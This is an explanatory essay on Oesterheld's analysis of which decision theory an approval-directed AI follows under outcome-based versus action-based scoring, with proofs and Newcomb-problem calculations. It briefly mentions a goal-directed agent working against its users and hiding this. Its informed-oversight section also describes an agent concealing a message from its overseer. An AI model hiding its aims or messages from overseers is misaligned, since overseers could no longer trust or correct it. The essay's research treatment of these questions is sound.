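# Caspar Oesterheld on the implicit decision theory of approval-directed agents

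## Newcomb's problem, two decision theories and agents that seek approval

In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Caspar Oesterheld (2019) asks which theory of rational choice an AI in effect follows when it picks actions to get the highest score from an overseer, the person, program or reward function that grades it. He concludes that the AI's own theory determines its behavior if the overseer grades observed results, but that the theory implicit in the grading does if the overseer looks only at the action.

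Oesterheld, then at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin, submitted the paper to the philosophy journal *Synthese* in January 2018. It appeared online in 2019, in a special issue on decision theory and the future of AI, and is also dated 2021, the year of its journal volume. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, had already awarded him $2,000 for a post and paper on the subject. Paul Christiano, one of the prize's organizers, had proposed the kind of agent that the paper analyzes.

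Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. The usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. The disagreement makes no difference in most decisions, and it emerged only through an odd puzzle.

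### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the closed box or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor forecast the agent's choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The agent knows all of this, wants only money, and cannot change what is already in the closed box.

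| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Expected value, EDT | Expected value, CDT (50% chance of full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 | $501,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should take the action a with the highest E[U | a], the expected utility given that it takes a. An agent that takes only the closed box has a 90% chance of finding it full, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. An agent that takes both boxes has only a 10% chance of finding the closed box full, so its expected payoff is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Under EDT, the agent should therefore take one box.

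Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the highest value of E[U | do(a)], the expected utility if the action were set to a from outside the situation. The do(a) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) draw Newcomb's problem as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The agent's predisposition, the settled way of thinking on which the forecast is based, has an arrow to the act and also affects, through the forecast, the contents of the closed box. The act and the contents each have an arrow to the payoff, but no arrow runs from the act to the contents.

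Conditioning on "one box" means reasoning backwards and then forwards through this graph. An agent that takes one box probably had a one-boxing predisposition, so the predictor probably forecast one box, so the million is probably in the box. The operation do(one box) blocks that inference by cutting the arrow from the predisposition to the act. It fixes the act and recomputes only what lies downstream of it, which here is the payoff. The probabilities of the box's contents stay the same.

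Suppose the agent thinks the closed box is 50% likely to be full, as it should if it considers itself equally likely to take one box or both. Then taking only the closed box has an expected value of $500,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. At any probability p, taking only the closed box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so an agent following CDT always takes both.

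Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives essentially the same two definitions and clarifies that both expectations are calculated from the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. The theories therefore differ even when two agents share every belief about the boxes and the predictor.

Each side has a short argument that its supporters find close to decisive. One-boxers point out that most people who took one box left with a million, while most who took two left with a thousand, and argue that anyone who wants money should want to be in the first group. The case for two boxes can be made with an example from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, in which a friend has seen inside the closed box and can signal which choice would pay better. The friend would signal "both" whether the box is empty or full.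 The agent already knows this, so it may as well take both boxes without waiting for the signal.

Two-boxers also have a reply to the fact that one-boxers end up richer. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but their tickets did not make them rich. Likewise, the one-boxers chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while the two-boxers mostly chose between nothing and $1,000. On this view, Newcomb's problem rewards a kind of irrationality. Whether the reply succeeds depends on what it means for a theory to do well. Sjölander complains, with some justice, that authors on both sides declare one theory better without defining this.

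EDT also has an awkward case, the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, while escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under EDT, at least in its simple form, the agent should abstain because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining protects nobody. Under CDT, the agent should smoke. Some versions of EDT avoid this result, but in the best-known of these the agent also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reject both theories in favor of functional decision theory, in which the agent asks which output of its decision procedure would be best. Such an agent takes one box and smokes. Philosophers have argued over these cases for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus. Oesterheld does not try to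 settle the debate and analyzes only EDT and CDT.

### Why the problem comes up for machines

A Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which the agent's choice is evidence about something valuable that the choice does not cause. The definition does not require a near-infallible predictor, which would be rare. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that when the stakes are high enough, the predictor need only be slightly better than random. With the prizes above, EDT prefers one box if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

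Newcomb's problem can also arise without a predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are psychological twins who reason in the same way, in separate rooms, one twin's cooperation is strong evidence that the other cooperates too, but has no effect on the other's choice. EDT therefore recommends cooperation and CDT recommends defection. With suitable prizes, the payoffs match Newcomb's: $1,000,000 each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, $1,001,000 for the defector and nothing for the cooperator. The philosopher David Lewis observed in 1979 that the two problems are the same, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts.

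Oesterheld argues that the subject matters in practice because copies of a program, unlike human twins, can reason identically. Anyone can set up a Prisoner's Dilemma between two instances of the same source code, and successful software normally exists in many copies. In 2019 he conceded that copies of existing systems might meet only in rigid, pre-programmed ways, but he expected later systems to decide more freely.

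Such systems now exist. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that agents built on one language model "may literally use the same module for making decisions". They had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Deployed agents can face the same choice. When the prompt did not mention similarity, eight of the nine defected almost every time. When given a score, six of the nine never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker beyond its control, much as CDT would. These results are weak evidence that any of the models has a settled decision theory, because there were only ten samples per setting and two models responded even to similarity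 scores that were random noise.

For AI, the philosophers' dispute splits into two questions. The first is which decision theory we want an AI to follow. The second is how to get an AI to follow a given theory or, conversely, which theory a given design already follows.

The first question differs slightly from the old question of what is rational, because someone convinced of CDT might still not want to build it into a machine. A CDT agent that learned of Newcomb's problem before the predictor made its forecast would commit to taking one box, because committing at that stage would cause the million to be there. CDT therefore recommends partly replacing itself with something else. Oesterheld notes that EDT also recommends some self-modification.

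Oesterheld leaves aside the question of which decision theory is right, because it already has a large literature, and asks which theory an AI will follow, which had received much less attention. This seems a good choice, since engineers rarely pick a decision theory directly. They choose an architecture and a source of feedback for reasons unrelated to Newcomb's problem, and those choices lead to some pattern of behavior in Newcomb-like problems. Knowing the right theory would be of little use to a designer who couldn't tell which theory the machine would follow.

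### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Oesterheld examines a design from a 2014 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which the website Arbital hosts as *Approval directed agents*. The essay describes a human, Hugh, and an artificial agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the ratings are hypothetical and Hugh seldom gives real ones, one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can have far more time and help than the real one.

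Christiano contrasts Arthur with a goal-directed agent, which pursues outcomes. A goal-directed chess player looks for winning moves, whereas Arthur looks for moves that Hugh would rate highly and passes over a brilliant move if Hugh could never see its point. The quality of Arthur's decisions is therefore limited by whichever of the two is weaker. In return, Christiano hopes for milder failures. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide it from them. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur merely performs poorly in a way that somebody notices.

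The ratings must show how much better one action is than another, not just how the actions rank. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action and a fatal crossing scores the same 0 as a needless detour. Christiano suggests that Hugh judge the action by what was best beforehand or give ratings that reflect the utilities of the possible outcomes, and probably do both. In Oesterheld's model, the score is the overseer's estimate of expected utility. To compute this, the overseer must use either E[U | a] or E[U | do(a)], and that choice commits the overseer to a decision theory.

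Christiano's essay lists avoiding "lock-in" as one advantage of approval-direction. A goal-directed AI that starts with the wrong goal may never correct it, and Christiano thinks the same could be true of a bad decision theory. An approval-directed agent doesn't commit to either in advance. When it meets a situation nobody foresaw, it does what its overseer would most approve of, so the overseer can put off hard questions until they arise. The agent can even change its own decision procedure if the overseer approves of the change.

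About a year later Christiano restated the claim more strongly in *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital. There the agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), the extent to which its human operator would, on reflection, consider *a* a good action. "We don't commit to a particular formulation of decision theory," he writes, because if our best current theory has recognizably repugnant consequences, V will give a low score to acting on them. He also sees no obvious harm if the agent's internal search for high-scoring actions relies on a poor account of rational choice, since bad actions will still get bad scores. The one possible exception he raises is extortion aimed at some component of the agent, which he does not take very seriously.

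The same essay argues that an overseer can rate actions without knowing their outcomes. In one example, an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer can reward the right choice without finding the diamond, by working out which box is more likely to hold it given what the AI knows. The overseer is then judging the action itself, so their views about evidence and causation would naturally affect the rating.

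A rating given after the box is opened is different, and the first essay does not rule one out, since its list of resources that Hugh might use includes "the benefit of hindsight". In Newcomb's problem, an overseer with hindsight can count the money. Based on an online comment, Oesterheld reads Christiano as considering it crucial that the overseer look only at the action and never at its consequences. He also credits the 2014 essay with mentioning, but not proving, that the overseer's decision theory then governs the agent's choices. The claim about lock-in depends on restricting the overseer in this way, and Oesterheld's paper provides the missing proof and shows when the claim fails.

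## Whose decision theory prevails: the model and the proof

### The parts of the model

The proof needs a model in which an agent can face a Newcomb-like problem while an overseer scores what it does. Oesterheld uses a causal graph of a single decision, drawn from the agent's point of view.

The agent takes an action A. The history H is everything that happens in its environment, past and future. One part of the history, the causal past Hp, may influence the action, and the action may influence another part, the causal future Hf. The model treats the rest of the history as independent of the action. In Newcomb's problem, the causal past includes the agent's predisposition. It also includes the contents of the closed box, since they follow from the predisposition and the choice cannot change them. The money the agent leaves with is in the causal future.

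After the agent acts, the overseer assigns a score R. The overseer knows the action and may have an observation O of the world. Any part of the history can affect O. The overseer may also have private information Er about how to work out the score. Oesterheld includes Er partly because some of a human overseer's values may be hard to express in a form that the agent's algorithm can use. The overseer knows everything the agent knows.

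The score is distinct from the designer's preferences, which are represented by a utility function U. U(H) is the value of the history H that actually occurs. The agent may be unsure what U is, so Oesterheld treats U as a random variable too. He assumes that the score is the overseer's estimate of U(H), though an overseer could instead score by fixed rules, such as marking down every lie whatever its consequences. The agent tries only to get a high score, and it promotes U only to the extent that the scores lead it to.

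### Two formulas for the overseer, two for the agent

An overseer that doesn't know the whole history has to estimate U(H), and can do so in two ways. In the formulas below, er, a and o are particular values of Er, A and O.

(1) EDT overseer: r = E[U(H) | er, a, o]

(2) CDT overseer: r = E[U(H) | er, do(a), o]

The agent has the same choice when it works out which action will get the best score:

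(3) EDT agent: choose the a with the highest E[R | a]

(4) CDT agent: choose the a with the highest E[R | do(a)]

The whole system therefore contains two decision theories, which may differ. To an outsider who knows the designer's preferences, the agent will appear to maximize either E[U(H) | a] or E[U(H) | do(a)], and the proof establishes which.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* expresses the difference between the two kinds of formula compactly. Let s be a hidden state of the world, such as whether the closed box is full. The joint probability of s, the action a and the outcome e is P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a). An agent that conditions on its action keeps all three factors, and its belief about the hidden state becomes P(s | a). The do-operation deletes the middle factor, so the belief stays at P(s). Both theories then weigh the outcomes in the same way.

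### The awkward position of a CDT overseer

For an overseer who accepts EDT, formula (1) is the obvious choice. Suppose instead that she accepts CDT, and that the agent has just taken both boxes but she hasn't seen the money. How much utility should she think the agent achieved?

She should think it was probably $1,000. Oesterheld points out that supporters of the two theories agree on this. They disagree about how to choose, but both accept that the predictor is reliable, so even a committed two-boxer who has just asked for both boxes must expect the closed one to be empty. After the action, ordinary conditioning gives the best estimate of what it achieved, which is formula (1).

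But the agent chooses its action by predicting its score. With utility measured in dollars, formula (1) gives a score of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two, so an agent seeking a high score will take one box, which the overseer considers a mistake. She can prevent this by using formula (2), which gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two if she starts from a 50% chance that the closed box is full. These scores underestimate what the agent achieved by $400,000 if it takes one box and overestimate it by $400,000 if it takes both. Only the $1,000 difference between them is what a causal decision theorist thinks it should be.

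So she must either misstate how well the agent did or give it what she regards as a bad incentive. Oesterheld suggests that her main goal is arguably to get the agent to choose correctly, which favors formula (2). This seems right if the score has no other use. An overseer who also wanted a record of how much good her agent had done would have to keep it separately. From here on, "CDT overseer" means an overseer who scores by formula (2), whatever she believes about decision theory.

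### Scoring results and scoring actions

The CDT overseer's problem arose because she had not seen the money. If she had counted it, she would have had no reason to draw conclusions from the agent's choice, and the two formulas would have given the same score. Oesterheld makes this precise with two pairs of conditions.

Scoring is outcome-based if, for all er, a and o,

(5) E[U(H) | er, a, o] = E[U(H) | er, o]

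(6) E[U(H) | er, do(a), o] = E[U(H) | er, o]

Under these conditions, the overseer's observation is informative enough that considering the action as well would not change its estimate of utility, whether it treats the action as something it has learned or as something set from outside. The conditions can hold even if the overseer is uncertain about the utility. For example, it might count the agent's money without knowing how much good the money will do, as long as the agent's choice gives no further evidence about that.

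Scoring is action-based if, for all er, a and o,

(7) E[U(H) | er, a, o] = E[U(H) | er, a]

(8) E[U(H) | er, do(a), o] = E[U(H) | er, do(a)]

Here the observation adds nothing once the overseer has taken the action into account. Oesterheld's example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the overseer doesn't see the payoff, and the money secretly goes into whatever the utility function values. Another example is an agent whose choices correlate with those of agents too far away for the overseer to observe. These two kinds of scoring are extremes, and many real overseers would fall between them.

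Conditions (5) and (6) are both required, since neither implies the other. Condition (6) can hold without (5) when an action has no effect on anything valuable but is a symptom of something bad. Consider a version of the smoking lesion in which the agent gets no pleasure from smoking and the overseer observes nothing. Making the agent smoke would not change its expected utility, so (6) holds. But smokers tend to have the lesion, so learning that the agent smoked would lower the overseer's estimate, and (5) fails.

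For (5) to hold alone, what the action causes and what it is evidence for must cancel out exactly. In Newcomb's problem, this happens when the predictor is exactly 50.05% accurate, because taking one box and taking two then both have an expected payoff of $500,500 under EDT. An overseer that has observed nothing would not change its estimate on learning the choice, so (5) holds. But setting the choice to two boxes rather than one adds $1,000, so (6) fails. This would be rare in practice, but the proof for outcome-based scoring uses both conditions.

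### The eight combinations

There are two kinds of scoring, two decision theories for the agent and two for the overseer, which makes eight cases. The table gives Oesterheld's result for each and the scores the agent would expect in Newcomb's problem. The scores assume a 90% accurate predictor, utility equal to the money in dollars and, for CDT, a 50% prior probability that the closed box is full.

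| Scoring | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Resulting theory | Expected score, one box | Expected score, both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | EDT | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| Outcome-based | EDT | CDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| Outcome-based | CDT | EDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Outcome-based | CDT | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Action-based | EDT | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 |
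| Action-based | EDT | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Action-based | CDT | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| Action-based | CDT | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 |

In the first case, the overseer scores the agent by the money it leaves with, so leaving with $1,000 gives a score of 1,000. An EDT overseer and a CDT overseer would therefore always give the same score. But the agent has to choose before the money is counted, so it must assign its own probability to the closed box being full. An EDT agent lets that probability depend on its choice and takes one box, while a CDT agent does not and takes both.

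If the overseer sees only the agent's choice, the agent knows what score each option will get, because it knows how the overseer scores. An EDT overseer gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two, and these scores already include the overseer's estimate of how likely the closed box is to be full. The agent therefore takes one box, whether it uses CDT or EDT. A CDT overseer gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two, so either kind of agent takes both.

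A CDT agent that takes one box in this way is still following CDT, because taking one box causes a score of 900,000 and the agent wants only the score. Likewise, an EDT agent with a CDT overseer is still following EDT when it takes both boxes. It may fully expect the closed box to be empty, which would be bad news about the money, but it wants only the score, and 501,000 is the highest score it can get.

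In general, the decision theory that prevails is that of the party that has to estimate the part of the world the agent's choice is evidence about. The derivations below make this exact.

### The proof for outcome-based scoring

The main tool is the tower rule, which states that the average of one's future estimates equals one's present estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 30% and will get new data on Friday, equally likely to be good or bad. If bad data would raise the estimate to 50%, good data must lower it to 10%, because otherwise the forecaster would already have reason to change the 30%. The rule applies to the agent and the overseer because the overseer knows everything the agent knows and possibly more, so its later estimate of utility is a better-informed version of the agent's own.

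The tower rule is enough for the proof when the agent and overseer use the same decision theory, but the mismatched cases take more work. If both use EDT, the agent's expectation of the overseer's estimate is E[U(H) | a], and if both use CDT, it is E[U(H) | do(a)].

Take an EDT agent with a CDT overseer, under outcome-based scoring. The symbol Σ means a sum over all values of er and o.

1. E[R | a] = Σ P(er, o | a) × E[U(H) | er, do(a), o]. The agent averages the possible scores. Since it follows EDT, it weights each one by its probability given that the agent takes a. The overseer computes the scores by formula (2).
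2. = Σ P(er, o | a) × E[U(H) | er, o]. By condition (6), do(a) makes no difference to the overseer's estimate once it has seen o, so it can be dropped.
3. = Σ P(er, o | a) × E[U(H) | er, a, o]. By condition (5), learning a makes no difference either, so it can be added.
4. = E[U(H) | a]. This is the tower rule.

The tower rule does not apply at line 1, because the weights and the estimates come from different probability distributions. The weights are conditional on the agent taking a, while the estimates assume that an outside intervention sets the action to a. Averaging the estimates with these weights may not give a meaningful total. Lines 2 and 3 replace the overseer's estimates with equal estimates from the agent's distribution, so the rule then applies. The agent therefore maximizes utility by EDT, and the overseer's CDT has no effect.

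For a CDT agent with an EDT overseer, the same steps work in the other direction. The weights are now P(er, o | do(a)) and the overseer's estimates are E[U(H) | er, a, o]. Conditions (5) and (6) let us replace a with do(a) in the estimates, and the tower rule then gives E[U(H) | do(a)]. Oesterheld cautions that an intervention is not an ordinary event that one can learn about, but the tower rule still applies because the probabilities that result from an intervention form an ordinary probability distribution.

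### The proof for action-based scoring

Now take a CDT agent with an EDT overseer that looks only at the action. The sum is over the values of er alone.

1. E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a]. For this particular quantity, setting the action and seeing it come to the same thing.
2. = Σ P(er | a) × E[U(H) | er, a]. The overseer scores by formula (1), and by condition (7) its observation drops out.
3. = E[U(H) | a]. This is the tower rule again.

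The result is EDT, although the agent follows CDT. This depends entirely on line 1, which may look suspicious, since the whole dispute between the theories is about the difference between observing an action and intervening to set it.

Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, illustrates that difference with a barometer. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm, but someone who has forced the needle down should not, because readings and storms are normally linked through air pressure. But a person who decides whether to carry an umbrella only by looking at the dial will make the same decision whether the weather or another person moved the needle. Seeing a reading and setting it are therefore equivalent for predicting whether that person carries an umbrella.

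The second of Pearl's three rules for reasoning about interventions, in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), gives a general test for when setting an action is equivalent to observing it. In the simple case that matters here, one deletes every arrow that leaves the action in the causal graph. If no open path then connects the action to the quantity of interest, setting the action and observing it give the same probabilities for that quantity.

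Under action-based scoring, the only arrows into the score come from the action and from Er. Deleting the arrow from the action leaves the score connected only to Er, which has no connection to the action, so the score passes the test. The agent's causal past may still explain why it acted as it did and determine what is in the closed box, but it affects the score only through the action.

The remaining mismatched case, an EDT agent with a CDT overseer, needs only a small change. The agent's expected score is Σ P(er | a) × E[U(H) | er, do(a)], which again mixes two distributions. This time the weights can change to match the estimates, because Er is independent of the action and so P(er | a) = P(er) = P(er | do(a)). The tower rule then gives E[U(H) | do(a)], so the agent behaves as CDT recommends.

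The same test shows why the agent's theory matters again when the overseer looks at results. After we delete the arrows that leave the action, the action is still connected to the money through the agent's predisposition, and the money now determines the score. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, call this kind of route a backdoor path.

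MacDermott and colleagues also consider a version in which both boxes are transparent. The agent can already see whether the million is present, so its choice is no further evidence about it, and EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. An overseer that counts the money likewise knows whether the million was present, so EDT and CDT give it the same estimate. The agent it oversees chooses without that information, so for that agent the choice is still evidence about the million.

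## What the result implies for design, and where its assumptions give way

### Scoring before the results are in

Oesterheld draws two pieces of advice from the proof. Designers who want to leave decision theory to the overseer must make sure the overseer scores each action before learning anything new about the world. If they want the overseer to consider the results as well as the action, they need to give the agent and the overseer the same decision theory.

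A score given in advance is a forecast, which is less accurate than a score that reflects results, and Oesterheld warns that this may slow the agent's learning. It may not do so in Newcomb's problem. An EDT overseer who never sees the money gives 900,000 for one box every time. An overseer who counts the money gives 1,000,000 nine times in ten and 0 the tenth time, so the agent needs many trials to learn the average. The forecast is the steadier signal as long as the overseer is right about the predictor. If the overseer is wrong, more trials won't correct the agent, because every score repeats the same error. That seems to me a bigger problem than slower learning.

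Scoring the choice early is also not enough by itself. The predictor fills the closed box before the agent chooses, so an overseer could look inside and still score the choice before any money is paid out. If it saw the million, it would give 1,000,000 for one box and 1,001,000 for both, whichever decision theory it held. The agent wouldn't know what the overseer saw, so it would have to rely on its own theory. The designer must therefore keep the overseer from seeing anything that the agent's choice is evidence about, including events long before the choice.

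### Hindsight

Christiano's 2014 essay on Arbital lets the overseer, Hugh, rate actions with hindsight, but Christiano's later comment, as Oesterheld reads it, does not. In a Newcomb-like problem, this difference determines whose decision theory governs what the agent, Arthur, does. If Hugh looks only at the action, Hugh's theory governs, and nobody has locked one in. If he rates with hindsight, Arthur's theory governs, and whoever built Arthur has locked it in. Arthur could still change his decision procedure, but he would use his existing theory to predict how well the change would turn out.

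The essay also sketches how Arthur might learn from examples. Hugh may rate any action, including past ones, at any moment, so he could wait to see an action's results before rating it. Arthur takes the action for which he predicts the highest rating.

Hindsight does no harm if Hugh keeps it out of the score. But Christiano suggests rating the bridge crossing either by what was best beforehand or by the utilities of the outcomes, and these two methods differ in Newcomb's problem. Hugh needs a decision theory to judge what was best beforehand, but he can rate the outcome just by counting the money.

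### Cooperation with agents that nobody can observe

In some Newcomb-like problems, the overseer never sees the relevant results. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, builds such a case from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must each reply C or D without talking to one another. Replying C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, and replying D adds $5 to the player's own. Each player gets $38 if all reply C and $5 if all reply D. Hofstadter thought that people who reason alike should expect to choose alike and therefore cooperate by replying C, an idea he called superrationality.

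Oesterheld argues that the universe is probably big enough to hold many agents who reason as we do but want different things. Each can sometimes do a lot for the others' goals with little harm to its own, and none can affect or observe what the others choose.

Suppose an AI plays Hofstadter's game with 19 other approval-directed agents, and its overseer scores it by the AI's expected payoff. Let p be the probability that any given other agent makes the same choice as the AI. An EDT overseer scores cooperating at 38p and defecting at 5 + 38(1 − p), so it prefers cooperating if p is above about 57%. A CDT overseer always scores defecting 5 higher than cooperating. Because the overseer never learns the results, it bases the score on the action, and its decision theory determines whether the AI cooperates.

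In the multiverse paper, Oesterheld says that work on getting AIs to reason by the right decision theory could be among the most effective ways to do good. He adds that developers don't have to write the theory into the AI explicitly, because it may result from architectural choices. One such choice, according to the later proof, is the formula used to calculate the score.

The result also weakens an advantage Oesterheld had hoped for. An AI that worked out this kind of cooperation itself could correct human mistakes, and it could stop spending resources on distant agents if it found that there were none. An approval-directed AI would act on that discovery only if its overseer accepted it. For the AI to cooperate at all, the overseer would also have to care about what happens far away and believe in the correlation. An EDT overseer who puts p at 50% prefers D by $5, just as a CDT overseer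 does.

### When the overseer sees part of the result

The advice to match the two theories depends only on the tower rule. The proof for a matched pair uses none of conditions (5) to (8), so the pair follows its shared theory regardless of how much the overseer sees.

Oesterheld leaves open what a mismatched pair does between the two extremes, but we can calculate it for Newcomb's problem. We can assume the overseer sees the agent's choice and a signal, "full" or "empty", that is right about the closed box with probability q. The scoring is action-based at q = 50%, where the signal carries no information, and outcome-based at q = 100%, where the overseer knows what is in the box. As before, the predictor is 90% accurate and the prior probability that the box is full is 50%.

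Take a CDT agent with an EDT overseer, and write e for the signal's error rate, 1 − q. The overseer treats both the signal and the choice as evidence. After one box and "full", Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1e) that the box is full. After one box and "empty", it gives 0.9e / (0.9e + 0.1q). For an agent that takes both boxes, 0.9 and 0.1 change places. When e is very small, the four probabilities come to roughly:

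- one box, "full": 1 − e/9
- one box, "empty": 9e
- both boxes, "full": 1 − 9e
- both boxes, "empty": e/9

The agent, following CDT, expects each signal half the time whatever it does. Averaged over the signals, the overseer's probability that the box is full is higher by (9 − 1/9)e, or about 8.89e, if the agent takes one box. One-boxing therefore adds 8.89e × $1,000,000 to the score, while two-boxing adds the $1,000 in the open box. The agent takes one box unless the signal errs less than about once in 8,900 times. Most of the effect comes from the overseer doubting surprising signals, such as a signal that a one-boxer's box is empty.

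If the agent uses EDT and the overseer uses CDT, the overseer does not treat the agent's choice as evidence about the box. It puts the probability of a full box at q after a "full" signal and 1 − q after "empty", so the score is (2q − 1) × $1,000,000 higher after "full" than after "empty". The agent does treat its choice as evidence. It expects "full" with probability 0.1 + 0.8q if it takes one box and 0.9 − 0.8q if it takes both, a difference of 0.8(2q − 1). Through the signal, one-boxing therefore raises the expected score by 0.8(2q − 1)² × $1,000,000. This exceeds the $1,000 from the second box when (2q − 1)² is above 0.00125, or when q is above about 0.518.

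| Accuracy of the signal, q | CDT agent, EDT overseer: one box | CDT agent, EDT overseer: both boxes | EDT agent, CDT overseer: one box | EDT agent, CDT overseer: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900,000 | 101,000 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 60% | 894,089 | 106,911 | 516,000 | 485,000 |
| 99% | 541,106 | 459,894 | 884,160 | 116,840 |
| 99.99% | 500,444 | 500,556 | 899,840 | 101,160 |
| 100% | 500,000 | 501,000 | 900,000 | 101,000 |

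Over almost the whole range, both mismatched systems take one box because of the size of the prizes, not because EDT is the stronger theory. The closed box's prize is 1,000 times the open box's, so even a faint evidential link between the choice and the score outweighs the sure $1,000. With $100,000 in the open box, the CDT agent would switch to both boxes once the signal erred less than about once in 81 times, and the EDT agent would need q above about 0.677 to take one. A designer who wants CDT behavior when the stakes are lopsided needs both parties to follow CDT, because making the scoring nearly outcome-based or nearly action-based isn't enough.

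### What the overseer must know and measure

The tower rule applies only because the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Suppose the agent knows the predictor is 90% accurate, while the overseer sees only the agent's choice and thinks the predictor guesses at random. Both agent and overseer follow EDT. The overseer scores one box at 500,000 and both at 501,000, so the agent takes both, even though by its own estimate one box is worth 900,000 and both are worth 101,000. The agent's expectation of the overseer's estimate no longer equals its own estimate, and from the outside the pair looks like a CDT agent. If the overseer scored the agent by counting the money received, the overseer's ignorance of the predictor would not matter. So designers who follow the advice to score in advance depend more heavily on what the overseer knows.

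Oesterheld makes the assumption so that the agent has proper incentives, but doesn't say how to make it hold. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why this is hard even if the overseer is smarter than the agent. Suppose an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands in part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but if there are many solutions, it may not find one that matches the agent's part, and then it can't tell whether that part is correct.

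Here the agent could show the rest of its work. That fails if the overseer wants cat pictures with no hidden message, since the agent has no short proof that a message is absent. The overseer might also read the agent's thoughts, but it would then need to understand how the agent thinks.

The result also assumes that the score is an expected utility. Oesterheld defends this because people usually care about outcomes, such as whether a car arrived on time or somebody got hurt. He concedes that the tower rule does not carry over to decision theories that compute something else. Part of the result still holds for an agent that chooses the action with the best worst-case score. If the overseer counts the money, taking one box might score 0 while taking both scores at least 1,000, so the agent takes both. If an EDT overseer looks only at the choice, the agent knows that taking one box will score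 900,000 and taking both will score 101,000, so it takes one. Its own attitude to uncertainty does not affect this choice, because it can predict each score with certainty.

### Copies and sequences

Oesterheld's model leaves out the kind of correlation he uses to motivate the subject. Two copies of a program give the same output because they perform the same computation, and neither output causes the other. An ordinary causal graph explains such a correlation by a common cause, and the correlation disappears for anyone who already knows that cause. But someone who knew the copies' shared source code and had not yet run it would still learn one copy's output from the other's. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* acknowledges the same gap in its own causal graphs.

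Oesterheld suggests two fixes in a footnote. The first treats the output of the abstract algorithm as a common cause of what both copies do. His proofs then apply directly, although CDT may recommend different actions. The second adds non-causal links to the graph, which requires a new definition of CDT and new proofs. He expects the results to hold with these links too, because CDT and EDT would probably treat them like arrows pointing into the action.

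The proof for action-based scoring requires the overseer's private information to be independent of the agent's action. This is plausible when the agent's copies are elsewhere in the world, but less so if the overseer is itself a copy. If the two think alike, the agent's choice may be evidence about how the overseer will score it. An EDT agent would take that evidence into account and a CDT agent would not, so the agent's decision theory could matter even though the overseer saw only the action.

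The model also covers only a single decision. Oesterheld notes that this decision can be the choice of a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation), which is what reinforcement learning algorithms usually choose. But he lists extending the model to sequences of decisions as an open question.

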